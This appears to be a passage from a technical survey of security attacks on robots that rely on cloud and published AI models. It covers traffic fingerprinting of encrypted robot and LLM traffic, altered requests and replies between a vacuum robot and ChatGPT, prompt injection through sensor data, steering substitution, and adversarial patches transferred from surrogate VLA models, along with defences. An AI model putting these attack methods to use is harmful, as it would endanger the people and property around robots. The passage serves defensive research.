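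A nonlinear plant is harder to attack. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) cites earlier work which found that a zero-dynamics attack designed on a linearised model of a nonlinear system is not guaranteed to be stealthy, although that work also developed a version of the attack for uncertain nonlinear systems. In the covert attack, subtraction works because the effects of the controller's commands and the attacker's commands add up. When they don't, the attacker has to simulate the plant. *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (2023) extends the covert attack this way, assuming the attacker's estimate of the dynamics can serve as a simulator. The simulator produces a water level for a tank, but for the delivery robot it would have to produce the picture that the camera would have taken if the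 robot had obeyed the cloud model.

The single ratio from the one-state example (1.67 per unit injected, for injections of every size) also doesn't apply to a nonlinear plant. After testing a model with small injections, neither an attacker nor an evaluator can be sure how much a large one will reveal.

Replay attacks carry over to robots most directly because they need no equations, but the tank experiment makes them look more effective than they would be against a moving robot. The tanks were held at a constant set point, where old readings look like new ones. A moving robot's camera images change as it turns, so yesterday's recording won't match today's commands. The recording would match much better while the robot is parked.

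Anand and colleagues list nonlinear systems among the open problems and find few ways to measure what a stealthy attacker can do to them. *Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) begins to fill this gap by extending worst-case analysis of stealthy attacks from linear to nonlinear systems. Controllers built from data without a model of the plant raise another problem, because the usual detector needs such a model to compute its residue. Anand and colleagues do not settle whether an evaluator of such a system should assume that the attacker has the true model or, like the operator, only data.

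## A collaborative robot whose encrypted traffic is overheard

Some attackers on the water tanks could read the commands and sensor readings. An operator can prevent this by encrypting the link, usually with TLS (Transport Layer Security, which also protects web pages). If each end also verifies the other's identity, an attacker on the link cannot read the messages, and any changes the attacker makes to them will be detected.

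TLS leaves the size, direction and timing of the messages visible. For the ciphers in common use, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation

$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. A command that is 40 bytes longer therefore produces an encrypted message that is 40 bytes longer. So reading access, one of the three measures that Teixeira and colleagues use to classify attackers, comes in degrees. In their notation, the set $\mathcal{I}_k$ of data the attacker has collected no longer contains commands and readings, only a list of lengths, directions and times.

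In *On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic*, Tang, Barradas and colleagues (2023) measured how much an eavesdropper can learn from such a list. A collaborative robot works in close contact with people. In their example, the robot is in a patient's home and its controller is in a hospital. The attacker taps the home's Internet connection but can't decrypt the traffic or tamper with the robot or controller. He also owns a robot and controller of the same model and version, with unrestricted access to the API (the set of commands that programs can send to the robot). He wants to know what the patient's robot is doing, because a sequence of movements specific to one therapy would reveal the treatment.

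The robot in the experiment was a Kinova Gen3, a commercially available arm used in healthcare and research. A workstation sent it scripted commands over an Ethernet cable, encrypted with TLS, and the researchers recorded the packets at the workstation. The arm picked up and placed an object, poured water, turned on a switch or pressed a key. The researchers recorded each action 50 times, varying the speed, path and object position, and each recording lasted 5 to 30 seconds.

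### From packets to a named action

Tang and colleagues first looked at the traffic that individual commands produce. A command to move the arm in a straight line is short, and the robot usually sends back a long feedback packet. A command that sets the gripper's position produces packets of just over 100 bytes in both directions. The same command produces a similar pattern each time, so an attacker can record the pattern on their own robot arm and keep it as a template.

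He then searches the victim's traffic for the template by sliding it along the recording and computing, at each position $m$,

$$r[m] = \sum_n x[n]\, y[n+m]$$

where $x$ is the template and $y$ is the recorded traffic. Suppose the template is (1, 3) and the recording is (0, 1, 3, 0, 1, 1). The sums at the five positions are 3, 10, 3, 3 and 4. Dividing by 10, the template's score against itself, gives 0.3, 1.0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. A threshold of 0.9 picks out the one place where the command occurs.

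The researchers used convolution, which is correlation with the template reversed, to identify commands that appear as a single burst, such as straight-line movements. A threshold of about 0.9 worked best. Ten different templates for each command gave about the same accuracy, so the attacker doesn't need a perfect example. Gripper-speed commands repeat for as long as the gripper moves. For these, the researchers used correlation and counted a match only if it lasted more than a second.

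The researchers used the number of groups of matches, their duration and the time between them as features. One recording of the arm turning on a switch contained six movement commands over 17 seconds, an average of 3.4 seconds apart. The researchers added general statistics, such as the number of packets, and trained XGBoost, a method that builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They trained it on nine tenths of the recordings and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every recording had been tested.

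The classifier identified the right action 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its few errors mostly confused pouring with picking and placing, or the switch with the key. Methods for identifying which website someone is visiting did much worse on the same recordings. Two using hand-designed features reached 69.5% and 71.5%, and two using deep learning reached 29% and 26.5%, probably in part because 200 recordings are too few for deep learning.

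The test assumed a closed world in which the robot performs only the four actions. If the patient's robot did something else, such as wiping a table, this classifier would still label the action as one of those four.

### What the second arm contributes

The attacker wiretaps the patient's connection to get the recording they want to interpret. Without the wiretap, they would learn nothing about the patient, even if they owned Kinova arms themselves.

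The attacker uses his own arm to learn which traffic patterns correspond to which actions. He can make it pour water 50 times and label the traffic, and he can issue one command at a time to get clean templates. With only the wiretap, he could still see when the robot is active and notice that certain patterns recur, but he would need another way to find out which pattern is pouring. A visitor who watches the robot for a few days while recording its traffic might be able to match patterns to actions. The attacker's own arm serves roughly the same purpose as a surrogate model in an attack on a classifier.

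The website methods were also trained on labelled recordings, and the best of them reached 71.5%, so the templates may account for much of the remaining gain. This comparison is only rough, because the classifiers differed too.

Tang and colleagues had no second arm, so their training and test recordings came from the same robot, on the same cable, running scripts written by the same people. They assumed that a classifier trained on the attacker's arm would work on the victim's, but did not test this. They also chose the threshold by its accuracy on these recordings, which may make the 97% slightly too high.

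Some evidence from a simpler robot suggests that traffic signatures carry over from one home to another. Ulsmåg, Lin and Lee (2024), in *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments*, recorded the encrypted traffic between a Roomba i7 and its cloud service in a home in Oslo. They triggered six kinds of event ten times each, including a cleaning run that starts automatically when the owner's phone leaves the house. Six packet sizes appeared near the start of all ten automatic runs. The researchers could also identify certain events when they tested their signatures in a different home. An eavesdropper who recognises the automatic run may learn that nobody is home.

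In an earlier experiment, described in *Can You Still See Me?*, Shah, Ahmed and Nagaraja (2022) studied a small uArm robot under direct human control. They identified single movements with about 60% accuracy and recovered whole warehouse tasks, such as packing or pushing, 84% to 97% of the time. Accuracy on single movements rose to nearly 100% when they added network delay, which is odd because the same delay applied to every movement. Their classifier relied most on the time of each packet, so it may have learned differences between recording sessions as well as between movements.

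The attacker in all three studies only listens. Encryption doesn't prevent an attacker from also blocking messages, and recognising individual commands would let him choose when to block them. Dropping the command that closes a gripper could have a greater effect than the random message losses had on the water tanks, although none of these studies tested this.

### Padding and constant traffic

Tang and colleagues tested two defences on the Kinova arm. The simpler one pads every packet up to a multiple of a fixed size, which hides the original packet sizes but not the timing of the commands. It adds data but no delay. With padding to multiples of 700 bytes, the classifier was still right more than 80% of the time. Multiples of 800 bytes reduced accuracy to about 70% and increased traffic by roughly 700%, as expected when many packets are only about 100 bytes long. At 1,000 bytes, accuracy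 fell to about 40%.

The other defence sends packets of a fixed size at a fixed interval $t_i$, with dummy packets when there is nothing to send. Longer messages must be split, and the robot cannot act until the last piece arrives. The researchers allowed a delay of $L = 0.001$ seconds, because the arm's control loop runs 1,000 times a second. At most $L/t_i$ pieces fit into that time, so a message that would need more is sent in larger pieces.

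With a packet size of 100 bytes and an interval of 0.0001 seconds, ten pieces fit, so a 900-byte message can travel as nine ordinary-looking packets. If the interval is 0.001 seconds, only one piece fits, so the message is sent whole and stands out. In the experiments, the two slower settings (0.01 and 0.001 seconds) brought accuracy below 40% only with a packet size of about 900 bytes. At 0.0001 seconds, accuracy fell to about 30% for every packet size. The defence doesn't hide an action's total duration, which the researchers think is why accuracy stayed above chance.

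Reducing accuracy to 31% required 478 times the original bandwidth, which the researchers consider impractical. The paper's text links this figure to an interval of 0.01 seconds, but the accuracy fits the results for 0.0001 seconds better, so the interval may be an error. By contrast, *Spying on the Smart Home* (2017) reports that constant-rate traffic hid activity on a variety of household devices with low bandwidth overhead and tolerable delays. A half-second delay is acceptable for a lamp but too long for a robot arm that is closing its gripper.

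Shah and colleagues instead sent their robot's traffic through Tor, a network that relays data through several computers in cells of equal size. The recovery rate for warehouse tasks fell to between 45% and 51%. Most commands still arrived within a second, but the researchers note that this delay may be too long in critical cases.

### Cloud language models

A cloud language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services stream the tokens to the user as they appear. The sizes of the encrypted packets then depend on the lengths of the tokens. McDonald and Bar Or describe a 2024 attack by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky, who inferred the sequence of token lengths and trained a language model to reconstruct plausible sentences from it.

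McDonald and Bar Or, of Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They put 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted responses. They report an area under the precision-recall curve above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. A classifier that finds every target conversation without a false alarm scores 100%.

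Because real conversations about any one topic are rare, the researchers also projected results for 10,000 other conversations per target. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The data are too limited to confirm this. Even if none of the 11,716 unrelated questions had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 3,900 (the 95% upper confidence limit). At that rate, an eavesdropper who catches 20% of the targets would raise about 13 false alarms for each correct one.

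The researchers notified providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or never replied. All the main results predate these fixes. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to each streamed piece, which lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on GPT-4o mini hosted by Microsoft. Sending tokens in groups of five, or injecting fake packets at two to three times the traffic, lowered the score for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini by a similar amount.

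In the accompanying blog post, *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft says the remaining risk on its own service is no longer practical. The score of 92.9% overstates that risk because target conversations were far more common in the test data than in real traffic. Even without protection, GPT-4o on Microsoft's service, which scored 90.1%, gave a projected precision of about 1% with 10,000 other conversations for each target. For GPT-4o mini, which scored 93.4%, the projected precision was 100% if the eavesdropper aimed to catch 5% of the targets, but 2.3% if he aimed for 10%. Microsoft's judgement is therefore reasonable for an eavesdropper searching a large population for a rare topic.

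An eavesdropper might also learn which model is answering and what kind of request it received. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, identified with 97.7% balanced accuracy which of ten language models was answering. From the response alone, they recognised the kind of request, such as code or mathematics, 67.4% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. The models ran on the researchers' own server, and the eavesdropper knew all the candidates in advance. Removing only the packet-size features or only the timing features barely reduced accuracy in identifying the model, because bursts of consecutive packets carry much of the same information. The researchers conclude that a defence has to reshape the whole pattern of traffic.

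They also measured how accuracy changes when the attacker's preparation doesn't match the target. For groups of language-model agents working on a shared task, a classifier recognised the task 83% of the time when the agents were organised as in training, but only 52% when they were organised differently. This drop is a reason for caution about the second Kinova arm, which was not tested.

### Robots with a cloud planner

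None of these experiments recorded traffic from a robot that takes its plans from a cloud language model. The robot studies show that control traffic can reveal actions, and the language-model studies show that streamed answers can reveal topics. Together they suggest, but do not demonstrate, that the delivery robot's encrypted plans would reveal where it is turning.

The robot would in some ways be an easier target than a chatbot user. Its planner chooses from a small set of commands, and an attacker with the same robot can record the traffic each one produces. The attacker also already knows which robot he is listening to, so he only has to tell a few actions apart rather than find one conversation among 10,000. Microsoft's assessment of the remaining risk doesn't cover this case.

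Unlike the Kinova arm, this robot can wait for a complete plan before it moves. The service then doesn't need to stream the answer, and the eavesdropper sees only its total size and the time it took. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, total response volume alone identified the model 23% of the time, compared with 87% for burst sizes. Padding every plan to the same length would hide the total size as well. This would add little traffic for a few lines of text, but padding the camera pictures that the robot sends would add much more.

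## A vacuum robot and a small self-driving car with messages altered in transit

An eavesdropper on a well-encrypted link has to infer what a robot is doing from the sizes and timing of its messages. If the encryption is missing or badly set up, an attacker between the robot and its model can read and change the messages. In *From Prompts to Motors*, Shaikh, Varol and Virkki (2025) tested this on a vacuum robot that gets its plans from ChatGPT.

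The researchers began with a command-line simulation of the exchange between robot and model, then built a tabletop version, and finally fitted a commercial robot vacuum with a Raspberry Pi, a small computer. The Pi connected the vacuum to ChatGPT, and a model called YOLO detected objects around the vacuum. The robot and the model exchanged messages in JSON, a text format that gives each value a readable label, so someone who opens a message can usually tell which part describes the obstacles and which part holds the command. Shaikh and colleagues call their threat model gray-box and define it by the attacker's ability to intercept, inject and manipulate these messages.

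They tried four attacks, two on requests and two on replies, with ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o mini and ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the paper's abstract, which gives no success rates, a remote attacker could bypass safety protocols, override motor commands and give the user false feedback. Two surveys describe the attacks in more detail. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the attacker could remove information about obstacles from a request, or replace a safe reply with unsafe motor commands. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the model tells the vacuum to stop cleaning, and the attacker changes the message to an instruction to continue.

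This shows that the attack can work on one robot that the researchers built themselves. Commercial model services normally require TLS, so on a real product the attacker would first need a way around it. Some products have had security weaknesses. Kaspersky's *Ecovacs robot vacuums get hacked* describes work by the security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, who found that an attacker could reach the camera and microphone feed of Ecovacs vacuums, partly by intercepting data when an owner uses the app on an insecure network. An attacker can also get between the two ends of a connection by setting up his own WiFi access point, according to *IoT and Man-in-the-Middle Attacks* (2023).

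*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 58 records of attacks on machines that use large AI models and 61 records of defences, and found networking and middleware (the software that passes messages between a robot's parts) comparatively underexplored. It also warns that the number of papers measures researchers' attention, not the probability of an attack.

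### Altered requests and altered replies

Let $x$ be the request that the robot sends, $g$ the remote model, and $T$ the software on the robot that checks the reply and turns it into motor commands. Without an attack, the robot carries out $T(g(x))$. The attacker can interfere in two places:

$$\text{altered request: } T(g(x')) \qquad\qquad \text{altered reply: } T(y')$$

The model $g$ doesn't appear in the second expression, so its robustness is irrelevant to an altered reply.

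Altering a request works only if the model responds as the attacker hopes. Suppose the vacuum is approaching a bowl of water and lists the bowl in its request, but the attacker deletes that entry. The model then plans for an empty floor and sends the vacuum into the bowl. A better model can't prevent this unless it also receives something that contradicts the altered list, such as a camera image showing the bowl or an earlier message mentioning it.

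The attacker can also add text that reads like an instruction, which researchers call prompt injection. Here the choice of model matters, since one model may follow the planted instruction while another ignores it. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) studies an attacker who can plant text in the information one robot in a team receives about its surroundings, leaving the other robots' inputs intact. He knows that the robots plan with an LLM and can observe their names and environment, but he doesn't know the system prompt or how the software assembles a request. The paper calls him black-box, although he can alter a channel inside the system. It also assumes that the robots have no runtime filters. Filters may stop some planted instructions, but an attacker can disguise the instructions to get past them. In *RIPA*, a study of prompt injection through robots' sensor data, Dorzhiev (2026)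 lists 19 disguised inputs for getting past a firewall.

Comparing the three ChatGPT models in the vacuum study is therefore useful only for altered requests, because some models may be harder to mislead than others, and newer ones may react differently. For altered replies, all three should give the same result, apart from differences in answer format and response time. A company that upgrades its model therefore has no reason to expect fewer successful attacks that alter replies.

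For a single step, altering replies is at least as powerful as altering requests, because an attacker who can send any valid reply can send whatever the model would have produced from an altered request. An attacker may still prefer to alter requests, because the server's log will then show that the model produced the harmful plan, and investigators may mistake the attack for a model error. If the server keeps a history of the conversation, one false entry can also affect later plans. Comparing the device's log with the server's would expose either attack.

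The attacker may have to keep replacing replies, or alter the requests as well, because the next request may lead the model to correct the effect of an altered reply. If he can alter both requests and replies, he can attempt a covert attack like Smith's on the irrigation canals. If the reply also contains the text the owner reads, he can report that cleaning has stopped while the vacuum keeps cleaning.

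### What the attacker has to know

| | To alter a request | To alter a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Where the request describes the scene or the task | Where the reply holds the command |
| Valid content | Descriptions that the model will take as genuine | Commands and values that the robot accepts |
| Timing | When a false description would matter | When a false command would matter, and how long the robot waits for a reply |
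| The model | Roughly how it reacts to a false scene | Nothing |
| Weights | Not needed | Not needed |

An attacker who can read the channel can learn most of this by watching it. A few recorded exchanges reveal the format, and a longer recording reveals the commands the robot uses in normal operation. The recording won't contain commands that the robot accepts but rarely receives, such as one for a factory test, so the attacker needs documentation or their own robot to learn those.

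The attacker has to pay more attention to timing. "Continue" is harmless in an empty corridor but not when the owner has just told the vacuum to stop, so he has to read the requests or see the robot to know when to send it. He also has to relay all the other messages without noticeable delay. He has more time to do this with a robot that is designed to wait a second or two for a language model's answer than with a motor controller that needs a new value every few hundredths of a second.

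### Corrupted pictures and corrupted steering

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, altered the data going into and coming out of a vision model in a small self-driving vehicle and measured how far the steering moved. They used two research vehicles, a JetRacer and a Yahboom X3, and took their main measurements on the Yahboom, which has the more powerful computer.

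The car's camera takes 30 pictures a second. Software keeps the lower half of each picture, which shows the road, and a neural network called ResNet-18 uses it to estimate the coordinates of a point for the car to drive toward. The horizontal coordinate sets the steering, and the vertical one influences the speed.

Each run lasted 13 seconds, five without interference and eight with it, and the researchers ran each attack ten times. They added noise to the camera pictures, blurred them, or replaced them with synthetic pictures of a road. They also changed the network's steering value before it reached the motor controller, by adding a fixed amount, reversing the direction, or substituting a random or chosen value. To imitate a bad connection, they delayed and dropped pictures. The paper doesn't give the strength of the noise or the chosen steering value.

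| Interference | Steering deviation (mean ± standard deviation) | Rise in processing time | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 ± 0.012 | – | – |
| Noise in the picture | 0.196 ± 0.048 | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| Synthetic picture | 0.342 ± 0.072 | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Chosen steering value | 0.723 ± 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Delayed pictures | 0.067 ± 0.029 | 1,317% | 75.4% |
| Dropped pictures | 0.083 ± 0.056 | 25.3% | 74.8% |

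Steering deviation is the difference between the steering value under attack and the average value in an unattacked run, measured in the software's own units. On average, substituting a steering value caused about twice as much deviation as a synthetic picture did.

That average is unreliable because its standard deviation is almost as large as the mean. The paper also doesn't mark the result as statistically significant, although it does mark both results for altered pictures. A rough calculation from the published mean and standard deviation gives a p-value of about 0.01, or about 0.09 after correcting for eight comparisons. The large spread is also odd, because a fixed steering value should produce a similar deviation each time, and Nguyen and colleagues elsewhere describe the effect as a high, steady bias. The figure for processing time under delayed pictures is even less reliable, with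 a 95% confidence interval from −1,104% to 3,738%, yet the paper marks it as highly significant.

More runs wouldn't establish how much stronger steering-side attacks are, because their effect depends on the steering value the attacker chooses. A more extreme value produces a larger deviation, up to the controller's limits. An attacker who supplies a camera image instead has to accept whatever steering the network computes from it.

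The paper's threat model gives the attacker complete knowledge of the neural network, but sending a synthetic picture or substituting a steering value doesn't require it. As with the water tanks, the attacker's access made up for the missing knowledge. On average, the synthetic picture moved the steering slightly further (0.342) than a picture altered in one step using the network's weights (0.272).

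Nguyen and colleagues made these changes in software on the vehicle itself, where the neural network also ran. They sketch how an attacker could make the same changes from a proxy on the network, but the measurements come from the on-board version. The results therefore show what can happen once someone can change the data, but not how hard it is to gain that access. An attacker on a real network would add some delay while relaying messages, so the small timing changes in the table are probably smaller than those a real attack would cause.

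The researchers propose using these traces as "fingerprints" to recognise attacks. A large change in steering with normal processing time and frame rate would point to altered steering commands. However, a projector that cast false lane lines onto the road produced a similar pattern, with a deviation of 0.274 and no slowdown. Measuring the deviation also required unattacked runs on the same track, which a car on an unfamiliar road doesn't have. The researchers did not test a detector or measure whether the car left its lane or hit anything. The car drove at 1 to 2 metres per second, so each attack covered at most 16 metres.

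### Encryption and certificate checks

TLS checks the server's identity when a connection opens. The server sends a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular name. The robot has to verify the authority's signature, the name and the expiry date, and the server has to prove that it holds the matching secret key. The two ends then agree on session keys that an outsider can't compute.

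The attacker can copy the real certificate, since it is public, but he can't prove he holds the secret key. If he presents his own certificate, the name or the signature will be wrong. A robot that skips the check, perhaps because a developer turned it off for testing and forgot to turn it back on, will accept the attacker's certificate anyway, leaving the robot open to a man-in-the-middle attack despite the encryption.

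The server also has to verify the robot's identity, usually through a secret key or a certificate stored on the robot. Otherwise anyone could pose as the robot and send false requests.

TLS protects data only between the two programs that open the connection. In the vacuum, the connection to ChatGPT ends at the Raspberry Pi, and the commands then travel from there to the motors. Nguyen and colleagues changed the steering values on an internal link like this one, so encrypting the connection to the cloud would not have prevented the change.

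### Authentication and freshness

To guard against altered steering commands, Nguyen and colleagues recommend authenticating messages at the motor controller. The sender attaches a tag, a short code computed from the message and a secret key shared with the controller. The controller recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker who changes "stop" to "continue" needs a new tag and, without the key, can only guess it. Each guess at a 128-bit tag has a one in $2^{128}$ chance of being right.

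A tag on the command alone isn't enough, because the attacker can replay an old plan, as the attacker on the water tanks replayed sensor readings, or swap the replies to two requests. The tag should therefore cover more than the reply $y$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_k\big(n,\; h(x),\; y\big)$$

MAC stands for message authentication code, the function that computes the tag $t$ with the secret key $k$. The counter $n$ goes up with every message, and $h(x)$ is a digest, a short fingerprint of the request that the server received. The robot accepts a reply only if the tag is correct, $n$ is higher than in any reply it has already accepted, and $h(x)$ matches the request it just sent. The digest check also exposes altered requests, because if the attacker changes $x$ to $x'$, the server computes the digest of $x'$ and the robot finds a mismatch.

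A counter doesn't detect delay. If the attacker holds a plan for ten seconds and delivers it before any later one, the numbers are still in order. A timestamp would reveal the delay if the robot's and server's clocks agree. The robot can avoid relying on matching clocks by starting its own timer when it sends a request and rejecting any reply that arrives too late. The limit has to be longer than the model's usual response time, so the attacker can still delay a reply slightly without having it rejected. With a limit of two seconds, a car moving at 1.5 metres per second could be three metres past the place where it took the picture when the plan arrives.

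TLS numbers its records, so an attacker can't replay them within a connection. Separate tags and counters are useful where messages pass through a relay or wait in a queue before they reach the motors. A commercial model service may not attach such tags to its answers, in which case the operator's server has to add them. Anyone who breaks into that server can then tag any message.

### Safety checks on the robot

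A local check examines each command after it arrives, so it can block a dangerous command no matter who sent it. The simplest version limits the size of a command and how fast it can change. The research cars already had such limits, but substituting the steering value still moved the steering by 0.723 on average. Large alterations triggered the limits in only 1.8% of trials (a figure that must combine several sets of runs, since each attack had ten). These limits can miss dangerous commands because an ordinary command, such as a sharp left turn, can be safe or dangerous depending on what is to the left.

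A better check uses the robot's own sensors. Suppose an obstacle is $d$ metres ahead, the robot takes $\tau$ seconds to react, and it brakes at $a$ metres per second squared. It can safely drive at speed $v$ if

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} \leq d$$

If the robot has one metre of space, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², a command to drive at 1.8 m/s passes because the robot needs 0.99 metres to stop, but one to drive at 2 m/s fails because it needs 1.2 metres. An attacker on the network can't influence the result as long as the sensor readings stay on the robot.

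Huang and colleagues describe more general checks, which compute the states a robot could reach by following a plan and reject the plan if any of those states is unsafe. They also cite a system of safety rules that reduced the execution of unsafe plans from over 90% to under 2.5%. A system like this has to run on the robot to protect against altered replies. If it runs in the cloud next to the model, the attacker can replace the plan after it passes the check.

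A collision check would not catch a change from "stop cleaning" to "continue cleaning", because the vacuum can carry on without hitting anything. To catch the change, the robot has to compare the command with what the owner asked for. Gong and colleagues describe a defence against models with hidden backdoors in which a second language model makes this comparison before the robot acts, but it adds substantial delay. If the second model is also remote, its answer also travels over the network and needs the same protection. A simpler way to let the owner stop the robot is a stop button wired to the motors.

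Operators can also look for unusual messages. In work that Gong and colleagues review, researchers trained neural networks on a military ground robot's normal communication and operation so that deviations would reveal a man-in-the-middle attacker. The same survey covers Net-GPT, in which the attacker uses a language model to write messages that fit the conversation. Such messages would presumably be harder to detect. Authentication tags avoid this problem because an attacker without the key can't produce a valid tag, even for a plausible message.

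### Compromised endpoints and blocked messages

Encryption, tags and counters all rely on the machines at both ends being secure. Android Authority's *How one guy accidentally hacked all a company's robot vacuums* (2026) describes a case in which one end was not. The owner of a DJI Romo vacuum wanted to control it with a PlayStation controller, and insufficient authentication gave him access to data streams from DJI's entire fleet. Fortune (2026) puts the number of vacuums at 7,000. He did not need to intercept any messages, so stronger encryption on the link would not have stopped him. DJI has since fixed the main vulnerability.

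An attacker can also steal the credentials used to authenticate messages. Gong and colleagues report an attack that used a tampered installation package for SROS2, a set of security tools for the widely used robot software ROS 2. The package sent the robot's credentials to the attacker, who could then send false control or perception messages with valid authentication. Giving each robot its own key limits the damage from one theft. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it makes copying harder, although malware on the robot could still use the chip to authenticate false messages. In both cases, the local safety check still helps if it runs on hardware that the attacker hasn't reached.

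An attacker can also jam the WiFi, which cryptography can't prevent. In the car experiment, delayed or dropped pictures reduced the frame rate by about three quarters, so a car at 2 metres per second would travel 27 centimetres between pictures instead of 7. The steering changed little, but the car was driving slowly along a clearly marked track. The water levels also changed little when most sensor messages were lost.

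The effect of a blocked message depends on what the robot does without it. If the vacuum keeps cleaning until it receives a stop command, the attacker can drop that command and get the same result as changing "stop" to "continue", even if the link is well encrypted. If each command expires after a second unless a new one arrives, blocking the link stops the vacuum. A car in the middle of a junction needs a better fallback than stopping where it is, and it must be able to carry it out without the remote model.

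## Robot policies built on published models

An attacker who can rewrite the remote model's replies to a robot doesn't need to know anything about the model. If he can only change the camera's view, he has to predict how the model will react. He can often test his attack on a closely related model first, because developers tend to build robot models from ones that anyone can download.

Many of these policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which map camera images and an instruction to robot actions with no written plan in between. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts. A visual encoder turns each image into features (lists of numbers that summarise its content), a language model combines the features with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into movements. OpenVLA, a widely studied example, has seven billion parameters,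 and its developers published the weights.

A company that wants an arm to sort parcels would fine-tune such a model by training it further on demonstrations from its own robot, and might keep the new weights private. Biggio and Roli list what an attacker may know about a target. In this case, the attacker lacks the trained parameters $w$ and perhaps the training data, and has to use a substitute $\hat{w}$. The notation doesn't distinguish between a substitute he trained from scratch and the published model that the company fine-tuned, a difference that matters a great deal here.

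### The policy server

A VLA usually needs a larger graphics processor than a robot carries, so developers often run it on another machine, called a policy server. The robot sends its camera images and the state of its gripper, the server runs the model once, and the robot carries out the action it receives. *VLAgents* (Jülg, Gamal and colleagues, 2026) lists the servers that come with common models. OpenVLA's server uses HTTP, the π0 family's uses WebSocket, and the LeRobot framework's uses gRPC, a protocol for calling functions on another computer.

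Jülg and colleagues' own server compresses the pictures as JPEGs before sending them. Over a local network with two cameras, it handled up to 220 exchanges a second, about three times as many as the other servers. These figures exclude the model's computing time. The paper is about speed and doesn't discuss encryption or authentication. An operator who moves such a server from a laboratory network to a shared one has to add both, or other users of that network can read every picture.

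### Transfer from a surrogate

Let $g$ be the deployed model and $\hat{g}$ the public one, which serves as the surrogate. The attacker looks for one change $\delta$ that causes as much error as possible on the surrogate, averaged over many pictures $x$ with correct actions $y$, and then uses the same change against the target:

$$\delta^\star = \arg\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(\hat{g}(x+\delta),\, y)\big], \qquad \text{damage} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(g(x+\delta^\star),\, y)\big]$$

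The set $\mathcal{S}$ limits the change. It may allow a tiny alteration to every pixel, or any alteration inside a small area, called a patch. In *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the patch covers 5% of the picture, or about 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. To find $\delta^\star$, the attacker computes the surrogate's gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error. The target appears only in the second expression, so the attacker can prepare the whole attack without contacting the target.

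Whether the damage carries over depends largely on the features. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, assume that the target's features $f$ are roughly a linear function of the surrogate's features $\hat{f}$:

$$f(x) = \hat{f}(x)\,A + e(x)$$

Here $A$ is a fixed matrix and $e(x)$ is whatever the matrix fails to explain. Suppose a patch shifts the surrogate's features by $\hat{\Delta}$ and the target's by $\Delta$. Subtracting the equation for the clean picture from the one for the patched picture gives $\Delta = \hat{\Delta}A$ plus the change in $e$. If that change is never larger than $\varepsilon$, then

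$$\|\Delta\| \;\geq\; \sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\hat{\Delta}\| - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ can scale a vector. With a factor of 0.6, an $\varepsilon$ of 2 and a patch that shifts the surrogate's features by 10, the target's features must shift by at least 4.

Developers typically freeze the visual encoder or change it only slightly during robot training, according to Li and colleagues. If the surrogate and the target have the same frozen encoder, $A$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is zero, so the patch shifts both sets of features by the same amount. Fine-tuning the encoder makes the two models' features differ. Even with a frozen encoder, fine-tuning the rest of the model may change how it responds to the same features, which the inequality doesn't cover.

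Lu and colleagues checked the assumption and found that one linear map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features, and that correlations were close to 1 along the best-matched directions. But $\sigma_{\min}$ depends on the worst-matched direction, so these measurements don't show that the guaranteed shift is large, or even above zero. Their attack experiments are better evidence. When they removed the part of the attack that shifts features, the target's average success rate under attack rose from 61.5% to 85.75%, compared with 97% with no patch.

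### How far a patch carries

Fu and colleagues prepared a patch on one version of OpenVLA and tried it on 11 other models. They tested all of them for 500 runs each in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of manipulation tasks with four suites (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long).

| Target | Failure rate without attack | Failure rate with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate itself (OpenVLA, Spatial) | 16% | 100% |
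| OpenVLA tuned on the other three suites | 17–45% | 99.6–100% |
| UniVLA, four versions | 2–7% | 25–100% |
| CronusVLA, four versions | 4–14% | 12–28% |

The patch completely disabled the models most closely related to the surrogate and barely affected some of the more distant ones, so almost none of the 11 unseen targets had a failure rate near the paper's reported average of 61.64%. Those targets also failed about 13% of the time without a patch. Within the UniVLA family, the same patch caused a 100% failure rate on the version tuned for Object and 25% on the one tuned for Goal, so knowing a target's family is not enough to predict the result.

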